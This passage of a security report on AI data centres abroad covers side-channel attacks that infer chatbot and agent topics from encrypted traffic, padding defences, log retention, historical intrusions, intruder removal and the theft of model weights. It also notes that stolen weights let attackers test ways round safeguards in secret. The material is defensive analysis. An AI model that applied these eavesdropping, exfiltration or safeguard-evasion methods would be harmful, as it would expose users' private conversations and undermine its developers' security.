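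In *What Was Your Prompt?* (2024), Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues trained a language model to guess an AI assistant's answers from the lengths of their tokens. They accurately reconstructed 29% of the answers and inferred the topic of 55%. Some companies responded by adding random padding to each token or sending several tokens together.

In *Whisper Leak* (November 2025), Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or tested how much an eavesdropper could learn without reconstructing any text. They wrote 100 versions of a question about the legality of money laundering and put each version to 28 models about 100 times, mixed with some 11,700 unrelated questions from Quora. They trained classifiers to recognise the topic from the sizes and timing of the encrypted packets, and tested them on 20 versions of the question that the classifiers had not seen.

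Their score reaches 100% when a classifier ranks every conversation on the topic above every other conversation. In their results table, the best classifier scored above 98% for 12 of the 28 models, although they give the number as 17 in the text. The lowest score was 71%, for one of Amazon's models. Packet sizes alone were enough in most cases.

The test was easier than real surveillance because nearly half of the recorded conversations were about money laundering. McDonald and Bar Or therefore estimated the results if only one conversation in 10,000 was about it. For 17 models, they projected that an eavesdropper could find a fifth of the target conversations with no false alarms.

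That projection needs caution. With about 11,700 unrelated questions per model, a classifier that wrongly flagged one in 10,000 might make only one mistake, or none. In real traffic with one target in 10,000, the same classifier would raise about five false alarms for every target it found. Microsoft's *Whisper Leak* (2025) also warns that the amount and variety of the data limit the estimates. But the researchers tested only single questions. An agency that watched one person for months could wait for several alarms before acting, and would make fewer mistakes.

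Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *NetEcho*, went further and tried to recover whole conversations from medical and legal services. They first used each service as ordinary customers to learn what its traffic looked like, then had language models write text that fitted the victim's packets. They recovered about 80% of the answers and 55% of the prompts in the legal conversations, counting an attempt as successful if the text was at least 50% similar in meaning to the original. A reconstruction of the Mumbai lawyer's contract could therefore still have the wrong names and sums.

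No one has reported Whisper Leak being used outside the laboratory, according to iTnews' *AI providers plug metadata leak that exposed encrypted chat topics*. This is weak reassurance, because an attacker who only copies packets leaves no trace on the AI company's machines.

### Traffic from AI agents

An AI agent is a program in which a model plans a task and carries it out with tools such as a web browser. It may contact the model dozens of times and visit many websites, and each kind of task produces its own pattern of timing.

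In *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025), Zhang, Deng and colleagues identified with 87% accuracy which of 50 agents a person was using. The agents a person chose over time also pointed to their work. In a trial with 49 volunteers, the researchers' first three guesses from 12 occupational groups included the correct one 69% of the time, compared with 25% for random guesses.

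Running an agent on one's own computer does not stop its web traffic from revealing what the user asked. In *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents*, Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2025) studied agents that visit 70 to 140 websites to answer one question. The researchers recovered over 73% of the function and subject knowledge in the prompts from the website addresses and the timing of the visits alone. A law firm that runs its own model should therefore have it search locally stored documents where possible, because those searches never reach the internet.

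The studies from 2026 give a more mixed picture. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) had teams of agents work on ten kinds of task, such as fixing software or analysing contracts. They identified the kind of task from the agents' traffic about 85% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. When they could see only one agent's traffic, they were still right 67 to 78% of the time. But the models were small and ran on the researchers' own server, and the eavesdropper knew all ten possibilities in advance. Accuracy also fell from 83% to 52% when the researchers trained on teams organised in one way and tested on teams organised in another.

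Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *ANT*, recorded 3,114 agent runs on cloud servers in several places and compared 13 existing methods. The best method was right 72.7% of the time about which of five kinds of work an agent was doing. Seven missed more than half of the malicious runs, because those looked much like ordinary work.

*Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) lists the difficulties of this kind of analysis. Somebody has to capture traffic on its path and train a classifier for each agent and provider, and the result is a probability that does not identify the user. These difficulties would deter a curious neighbour more than a host state. A government with direct access to a telecom operator already has somewhere to capture traffic and can use the operator's records to find out whose connection it was.

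### Padding and batching

McDonald and Bar Or tried three defences. They report the results below for GPT-4o mini, on which the defences worked unusually poorly.

| Defence | Score before | Score after | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding on each token | 97.5% | 92.9% | Some extra data |
| Sending five tokens at a time | 98.2% | 94.8% | Text appears in small jumps |
| Adding fake packets at random moments | 98.1% | 93.3% | Two to three times the traffic |

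A fall of four or five points can matter a great deal when the topic is rare. Microsoft's version of the same model scored 93.4% in the main test. The researchers projected that, at that score, an eavesdropper trying to catch a fifth of the target conversations would be right about only 1.5% of the conversations they flagged. This supports Microsoft's view that its padding leaves no practical risk, though Microsoft was judging its own service, and only against the attacks its researchers had tried. For most other models, sending five tokens at a time removed most of the risk.

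OpenAI and xAI deployed protections in August 2025, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Other providers declined or did not answer. Google, Anthropic and Alibaba were already sending several tokens together, probably for other reasons. These protections may not cover people who use a model through another company's product. *NetEcho* examined seven common ways of building an AI service and found full defences in only one. A ministry or law firm that buys such a product should ask whether the seller pads its traffic.

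Disguising one feature of the traffic leaves others exposed. Pouryousef and colleagues could tell ten models apart 94% of the time using only bursts, which are runs of packets travelling in the same direction. After they removed all information about packet and burst sizes, they could still recognise an agent team's task more than half the time. A company therefore has to disguise timing as well as size.

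The strongest simple defence is to send the whole answer at once, padded to a standard length. If a model writes 50 tokens a second, the user would wait 18 seconds to see a 900-token answer. Many people would dislike that in a chat, but it hardly matters for a report an agent prepares overnight. For other uses, sending five tokens at a time is a reasonable default, since it still updates the screen ten times a second.

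Padding can also weaken the protection of the weights. If each of those 900 tokens carries 16 bytes of padding on average, a million answers an hour would need about 41 megabits per second instead of 9. Raising the egress limit to match would cut the time needed to steal 2 terabytes from about three weeks to four and a half days. A thief could also hide stolen data in the padding, since it looks random. The company should therefore add padding at the front-end server, after the traffic has passed the egress limit.

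### How long to keep conversations

An eavesdropper on a cable gets only what passes while the tap is running, but someone who copies a service's logs also gets the earlier conversations stored there. A service that produces a million answers an hour and keeps them for 30 days holds 720 million at any time. Keeping them for only three days reduces that to 72 million. Short retention therefore helps most against a single theft, a seizure of the machines or a legal demand for old conversations. It does little against an intruder who stays for a year and copies each day's logs before the company deletes them.

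A court can override a company's schedule for deleting users' conversations. In May 2025 an American court hearing The New York Times's copyright suit against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve conversations it would otherwise have deleted, including ones that users had erased. The order applied to new conversations until September. A promise to delete within 30 days should therefore say that a court can suspend it. A deletion schedule also doesn't cover copies made by an eavesdropper. GCHQ kept metadata from Tempora for 30 days, regardless of how long the services involved kept theirs.

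Users also want to return to old conversations, so the company can't delete everything. It can store the history on the user's own device, or encrypt it under a key that only the device holds. The device then sends the relevant part back to the server, where it is readable only while the model is working. But a user who loses the device and has no backup loses the history. The company can move the few conversations that safety monitoring has flagged to storage in its home country and still delete the rest on time.

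### Separate regions and requests sent home

A regional service gives each country or group of countries its own servers, logs and keys. If the Abu Dhabi data hall handles only Emirati users, an Emirati order or a theft there does not expose users in India. BlackBerry's history supports this arrangement. Its maker, RIM, had not put the codes of foreign phones in its Mumbai system, so Indian officials had to ask for them and could not have obtained them by seizing the equipment.

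Separation is expensive because each region needs spare capacity for its own busiest hour. Serving the newest model in every region also puts its weights in more buildings. The separation has to hold during failures too. If the company sends Indian traffic to Abu Dhabi whenever a site in Mumbai is full, Indian users are exposed at times when staff are unlikely to be watching the routing.

Some users may need protection from their own region's government. The company can send their requests to a data centre in its home country, but this adds a short delay, and the longer route has more places where the requests could be tapped. The company must decide which requests to send before any local machine reads them, because a server in Abu Dhabi that checks each prompt for sensitive content would already have exposed the sensitive ones. The choice should therefore depend on the account or on a setting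 on the user's device.

This routing can draw attention to the people it is meant to protect. If only 50 people in a country connect directly to Virginia, the telecom operator can list them. They are harder to pick out if a large organisation sends all its traffic home, including routine messages. The host country may still object, as the UAE did when BlackBerry sent data abroad. A company that wants to keep this option should write it into its agreement with the host before building, while it can still credibly threaten not to invest.

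### The limits on reading are disappearing

Prompts resemble the telegrams and telephone calls that agencies used to collect more closely than anything else in an AI data centre does. They pass through telecom operators that already have interception functions, and a government can ask for one named person's messages, as India did. Prompts may also be more revealing than telegrams, because people explain their situation to a chatbot to get a useful answer.

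Agencies that intercept communications have usually collected far more than they could review. The Berlin Tunnel, for example, produced a backlog of tapes. Software has eased this problem for some time. In 2015 The Intercept published leaked NSA documents about programs that turned recorded calls into rough transcripts, which analysts could search by keyword.

Language models can do much more of the reading. A million answers of 4 kilobytes each would take a person about 47,000 hours to read, or more than 20 working years. At the price RAND cited in 2024, a model could process them for less than $5,000. Processing the 150,000 telegrams that NSA analysts reviewed each month in SHAMROCK would cost about $100, if each contained 100 words. A model can also translate text and search by meaning instead of by word. An agency could ask it to find everyone who seems to be planning to leave a government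 job, even if none of them used a phrase that an analyst would have thought to search for.

The public record does not show how far intelligence agencies have gone in using models to read intercepted text. Models can clearly do it, since Weiss and colleagues and *NetEcho* used them to interpret encrypted traffic, which is harder than reading plain text. Errors still limit their usefulness. If a model wrongly flags one answer in 1,000, a service with 24 million answers a day will produce 24,000 false alarms daily. An agency can have a better model recheck those, but an analyst will still read some innocent people's conversations.

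Old recordings also become more valuable. A collector that stored readable messages for years without the staff to examine them can now go through them all, with questions nobody had thought of when it copied them. Users of an AI service used to be partly protected by being among millions. A company deciding how long to keep their conversations should now assume that whoever takes the logs will read every one.

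## Finding an intruder and removing one

An AI company can take every sensible precaution and still let an intruder in. Its losses then depend on how soon somebody notices and whether the company can shut the intruder out of a building in another country. Earlier interception operations give some idea of how long finding and removing an intruder can take.

### How nine operations came to light

For Crypto AG, the dates in the table are the years of secret ownership. For Juniper, they run from the first altered software to the company's announcement.

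| Operation | Start | End | Length | How it came to light | Strength of the source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berlin Tunnel | May 1955 | April 1956 | 11 months | A Soviet agent in MI6 betrayed it before digging began | Strong: official records |
| Crypto AG | 1970 | 2018 | 48 years | Journalists obtained internal histories | Strong: leaked documents, confirmed by a Swiss inquiry |
| Ivy Bells | 1971 | 1981 | About 10 years | A former NSA analyst sold the secret | Strong on the betrayal; interviews for the rest |
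| Moscow typewriters | October 1976 | July 1984 | Almost 8 years | Another country's warning led to a search | Strong: official history |
| Athens | August 2004 | March 2005 | 7 months | A faulty update blocked text messages | Strong forensics on the method; culprit contested |
| Belgacom | 2010 or 2011 | September 2013 | 2 to 3 years | Engineers investigated email faults | Fairly strong: leaked documents and prosecutors' reported findings |
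| Juniper | September 2012 | December 2015 | Over 3 years | Juniper reviewed its own code | Strong forensics on the code; culprit contested |
| MUSCULAR | By December 2012 | Unknown | Unknown | Snowden leaked documents | Fairly strong: leaked documents |
| Salt Typhoon | 2021 or earlier | Unknown | About 3 years or more before discovery | Microsoft noticed unusual activity | Official on the intrusion; press reports on the discovery |

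The start date for Salt Typhoon comes from a joint advisory by the Australian Signals Directorate and other governments' agencies. The agencies warn that the hackers they describe may not match exactly what security companies call Salt Typhoon. The New York Times reported that the telecom companies might still not know about the hack if Microsoft's researchers had not spotted it, according to IEEE ComSoc's *WSJ* (2024).

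Only the Juniper case was discovered through anything like the victim's routine checks, and even there the customers whose traffic the code exposed had noticed nothing for three years. The other eight cases were revealed by insiders' betrayal, leaks to journalists, malfunctions and warnings from outside, two each. The Intercept reported that Belgacom employees noticed the email faults in the summer of 2012 but did not find the cause until June 2013.

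### Why the count misleads

The nine cases can't establish how often monitoring fails, even though it failed in eight of them, because companies may not disclose the intrusions it catches. Suppose intruders break into 100 companies. Monitoring catches 80 of them within a week, and the companies say nothing. Of the other 20 intrusions, ten come to light through leaks, faults and tips, and ten never do. A historian would then know of ten cases, none found by monitoring, although monitoring had caught 80 of the 100 intruders.

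Companies have little reason to publicise a failed attempt, and may not want future attackers to learn what gave it away. Long operations are also more likely to become public because they leave more time for a defector to talk or an update to go wrong, and nobody can count the operations that are still secret.

The United States and its allies ran at least five of the nine, but this partly reflects whose documents have leaked. The 2024 i-SOON leak came from a single Chinese hacking contractor, not an intelligence agency.

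The table therefore gives no detection rate, but it shows that some intruders stay for years. A thief would need 93 days to send a terabyte of weights over a 1-megabit-per-second connection. All eight operations of known length lasted longer than that, so none of these victims would have noticed such a theft in time.

Malfunctions and outside warnings deserve more attention than they usually get. A company can treat any fault that its engineers cannot explain within a few days as a possible intrusion. It can also publish a contact point for security researchers and other companies, staffed in its home country by someone with the authority to act. The warning that led to the discovery of the bugged typewriters in Moscow concerned another country's embassy, so the NSA might easily have dismissed it.

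### How T-Mobile cut a cable

Quick discoveries of intruders rarely become public, but T-Mobile described one in November 2024, after press reports that Salt Typhoon had hacked the company. In *An Update on Recent Cyberattacks Targeting the US Wireless Companies*, T-Mobile's chief security officer, Jeff Simon (2024), wrote that staff had detected attempts to get in during the previous few weeks. The attempts came through another operator's fixed-line network. T-Mobile cut its connection to that network, and the intruders reached no calls, texts or other sensitive customer data. Simon could not say whether the intruders belonged to Salt Typhoon.

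He told Cybersecurity Dive the following week that T-Mobile had noticed the intruders in fewer than ten days and that they had tried to reach less than 1% of its infrastructure. He said they "took advantage of how typical communications across networks works" rather than exploiting a software flaw. He declined to explain further because he did not want to reveal what the company had learned.

PhoneArena (2026) retells a fuller account that T-Mobile gave Bloomberg in August 2026. A router in a Californian data centre appeared to be communicating with another T-Mobile device near the company's headquarters in Bellevue, Washington, but when staff checked the Californian router, it was switched off. The traffic was coming from another operator's router in Chicago, which the intruders had disguised as the Californian one. Simon and his colleagues drove to the data centre near Bellevue and cut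 the device's cable with scissors.

This is the company's own account, and T-Mobile had a reputation to repair after a 2023 breach that exposed the data of 37 million customers. Simon wrote of "attempts", but Insurance Journal's *T-Mobile Caught Hackers Early, Averting Data Leak* (2024) cites unnamed people who said the hackers had gained access to a limited number of devices, including a T-Mobile router. In 2024 Simon said the company had not replaced the affected routers and saw no need to, but in the 2026 version he ordered staff to rip one out. Both could be true if the router he had removed was the switched-off one, but T-Mobile has not published enough to tell.

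The attribution has also become firmer without new public evidence. T-Mobile's November 2026 security report includes the episode in its account of Salt Typhoon. TeleSemana's *T-Mobile revela cómo contuvo a Salt Typhoon* (2026) notes that the report has too little technical detail for an outsider to reconstruct the attack or verify how far it went.

Cutting the cable was still a sound choice. An intruder who controls a router can make it ignore a command to disconnect, or falsely report that it has obeyed, but cannot send data through a cut cable. But T-Mobile could not clean the other operator's network, which Simon believed might still be compromised. When his staff later restarted the router in isolation, the intruders had gone, and it was too late to learn about them.

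To guard against this disguise, routers at an AI site should require a neighbouring device to prove its identity with a secret key before they trust it, because an address or a name is easy to copy. Staff should also check that every machine that appears to be communicating is switched on.

### Chinese carriers that lost their licences and stayed

T-Mobile owned the cable it cut, but removing somebody else's equipment can take much longer. Between 2019 and 2022, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) refused or withdrew the licences that the American subsidiaries of China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom needed to sell telecom services. *Stranger Pings* (2026), a bipartisan report published on 4 August by the House Select Committee on China, found that the three state-owned carriers had nevertheless kept equipment, data-centre space and network links in the United States. The FCC's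 orders had not required them to remove any of it.

The committee relied on subpoenaed company records, eight interviews under oath, and scans of the carriers' networks. China Telecom's subsidiary still had equipment at ten sites in seven metropolitan areas, and about a quarter of its transmission hardware came from Huawei. China Mobile's records listed 39 connection points in 27 buildings, and China Unicom had equipment in about ten data centres. American operators may have been linked to these carriers through routine connections to data centres, according to Insurance Journal (2026).

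The committee also looked for signs that the carriers' networks had helped Salt Typhoon. Every eight hours from 22 to 25 September 2024, just before the campaign became public, it checked the routes to 58 blocks of internet addresses linked to the hackers' servers. China Mobile's international network appeared on those routes at least 192 times.

A second set of data covered false claims about routes. Networks announce which addresses they can reach, and other networks mostly accept these announcements without checking them. A network that falsely claims an address can receive and copy traffic meant for that address. The committee counted 108,891 occasions between January 2018 and May 2025 when networks associated with China or Hong Kong claimed American addresses without permission.

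These figures do not prove that the carriers took part in the hack. A large carrier is on the routes to many servers unconnected to the hack, so 192 appearances mean little without a comparison to routes to other servers. The committee accepts that some of the false claims may have been configuration errors, and it does not allege that the carriers' employees knew about Salt Typhoon or helped it.

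China's embassy in Washington objected to what it called an overstretched idea of national security, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Beijing contests House Salt Typhoon report as Congress weighs a wider cleanup*. Li Yan of a state-run research institute in Beijing told the Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper, that the committee had not shown a causal link. He also said that analyses by Cisco, Microsoft and a Singaporean government agency had found no technical evidence that the hackers used Chinese carriers' infrastructure as a stepping stone. His point about causation is fair, but it does not affect the finding that the equipment stayed, which rests largely on the carriers' own records and testimony.

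The dispute was harder to settle because China Telecom's American operations centre keeps no logs of traffic flows. Without them, a senior engineer could not explain a surge in false route claims when the committee asked about it, and investigators could not reconstruct the traffic.

The committee wants Congress to pay for removing the riskiest equipment and to require logging until it is gone. An older programme to remove Huawei and ZTE equipment from American networks shows how slow removal can be. According to ComplexDiscovery, Congress first provided $1.9 billion, but the FCC approved cost estimates totalling $4.98 billion, and Congress took years to cover the difference. By June 2026, recipients had certified that the work was complete for 53 of 126 top-priority applications. Marc Rogers, a telecom security expert, called a wider programme economically unrealistic. James Mulvenon of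 the consultancy Pamir Consulting thought Salt Typhoon was serious enough to justify expelling the carriers.

An AI company could make the FCC's mistake on a smaller scale. If it cancels a contract with a telecom operator in Abu Dhabi, the operator's equipment may stay in the building, and the company's routers may still be configured to trust it. When a contract ends, the company should therefore work through a checklist of every device, cable, account and routing permission to remove.

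### Records outside the host's reach

The company should copy its security records to a computer outside the UAE, where neither an intruder in the hall nor the Emirati police can delete them. The records should cover administrators' actions, releases of decryption keys, attestation reports, router settings, visitors and door openings. The company also needs a minute-by-minute record of how much data left over each connection, because only that can show whether a thief had time to take a complete copy of the weights. Outside the hall, the company can monitor which networks announce a route to the site's addresses.

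At the earlier rate of 10,000 actions a day, administrators' records take up 10 megabytes a day, and per-minute totals for 100 connections, at 50 bytes each, add about 7 megabytes. Together they need less than 2 kilobits per second. If the company capped the logging link at 2 kilobits per second, an intruder would need more than a century to send out a terabyte through it, but could send an encryption key in a fraction of a second. The records should contain no prompts.

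Investigators in Athens had only five days of some logs. Even a two-year archive would not have reached back to the start of six of the eight operations whose length is known. Since a year of these records fits on a memory stick, the company can keep them for the life of the site.

### Who may disconnect the site

One person should be able to disconnect the site, but reconnecting it should require two people, because a mistaken disconnection interrupts service for some hours, while a mistaken reconnection could let an intruder finish a theft. The company can give the power to disconnect to a security officer on duty in its home country and to its senior employee in the hall. Neither should need permission from the landlord or a customer.

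Suppose a half-day shutdown costs $5 million and the theft of the newest weights would cost $1 billion. If disconnecting would stop the theft, a shutdown is worthwhile whenever the chance that a theft is under way exceeds 0.5%. Most alarms that meet that threshold will be false, so the officer needs to be able to act without fear of punishment for a reasonable mistake.

It can also be worthwhile to watch an intruder before removing him, since this may show how he got in and what else he controls. A thief who fills a 1-megabit-per-second connection for a day takes about 11 gigabytes, or 1% of a terabyte. The company could accept that loss to watch him for a day, provided it knew when he had started. Over a fast uncapped connection, he would take the whole terabyte within minutes. If the intruder is reading prompts, every hour of watching exposes more users, so the company should first send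 their traffic to another site.

At a shared site like Stargate UAE, the contract should name the company that decides when to disconnect, and staff have to practise doing it. A drill may reveal that they cut the main fibre but forgot the management link, or that the only person with a key to the cable room works for the landlord. If the Emirati authorities order local staff not to touch the cables, the officer in the home country can still stop releasing encryption keys.

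### Cancelling keys and clearing the hall

The company must cancel several kinds of key in the right order. The server in the United States should first stop releasing the key for the weights and remove the hall's machines from its approved list. No machine there can then load the model again, but those already running still have the key in memory, so staff must erase that memory or cut the power. Last, staff should create new passwords and new keys for the links on computers that have never connected to the site, because an intruder who controls an administrator's laptop would capture each new password as someone typed it.

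Drives keep their contents without power. If the hall has 1,000 servers with eight drives each, shredding them all at one drive a minute would take more than five days of continuous work. Erasing the keys to encrypted drives takes seconds, so the company would have to rely on encryption in a hurried exit. When it has time, it can also shred the drives in case someone has copied a key or later breaks the cipher.

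The operator should keep the routers, management controllers and servers closest to the intrusion instead of destroying them, because they may show how it worked. Staff should pack and seal this equipment and examine it in the United States. G42 probably owns the accelerators at Stargate UAE, so an American operator could not take or destroy them. It can still clear their memory and revoke their certificates, so that nobody can later present them as machines under its control.

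### Exit terms to agree before building

A company has most bargaining power before it invests. These terms would cost little to include at that stage.

| Term | What could happen without it |
|---|---|
| The company may disconnect immediately without anyone's consent | Lawyers argue while data leaves |
| It may erase models and destroy its own drives during a dispute | The landlord keeps the drives as security for unpaid rent |
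| Its staff may enter for 30 days after the contract ends | The landlord's technicians clear the racks |
| Suppliers remove their equipment and accounts by a fixed date | Their access outlasts the contract |
| A bank in a third country holds the removal budget from the start | Removal waits until somebody agrees to pay |
| An independent expert reviews any disconnection afterwards | Customers suspect that Washington ordered it |

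The Emirati side will also have demands, because a ministry that runs public services on an American model does not want the company or the American government to be able to shut those services off without warning. The company could promise a year's notice of a commercial withdrawal while keeping the right to disconnect immediately for security reasons. The ministry could keep an openly available model running on its own machines as a fallback, which would also make the company's staff less reluctant to disconnect.

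A contract helps with an orderly departure. If the host sends soldiers, it will probably ignore the contract's terms, and the company will have to rely on cancelling keys and erasing memory.

### What removal cannot undo

Removing an intruder who reads users' prompts protects any prompts they write later, but removing one who has already copied a model's weights doesn't undo the theft. He can run the copy on his own machines without authorization from the company's server. Cancelling the key doesn't help if he already has it, and a court is unlikely to recover the file from a foreign intelligence service.

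The company may not know whether the copy is complete. If the model fills a terabyte and the logs record 300 gigabytes more than expected leaving the hall, the thief could still have all the weights, because compressing them to a quarter of their size would shrink them to 250 gigabytes. The company should set its alarm for unexplained traffic far below a quarter of the model's size, and treat anything above that threshold as a possible theft of the whole model.

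Removing the intruder still protects later models. If a company releases a new version every six months, an intruder who stayed for about three years, as long as the altered code stayed in Juniper's firewalls, could steal six versions. If the company removed him after the first theft, he would have only one model, which would lose value as better ones appeared.

The stolen copy can also endanger models that were not stolen. The thief can test ways around its safeguards as often as they like without the company seeing, then use the successful ones against similar models still in service. The company should therefore run the same kinds of tests itself and strengthen the safeguards on its other models. It should also tell its home government which dangerous abilities the stolen model has.
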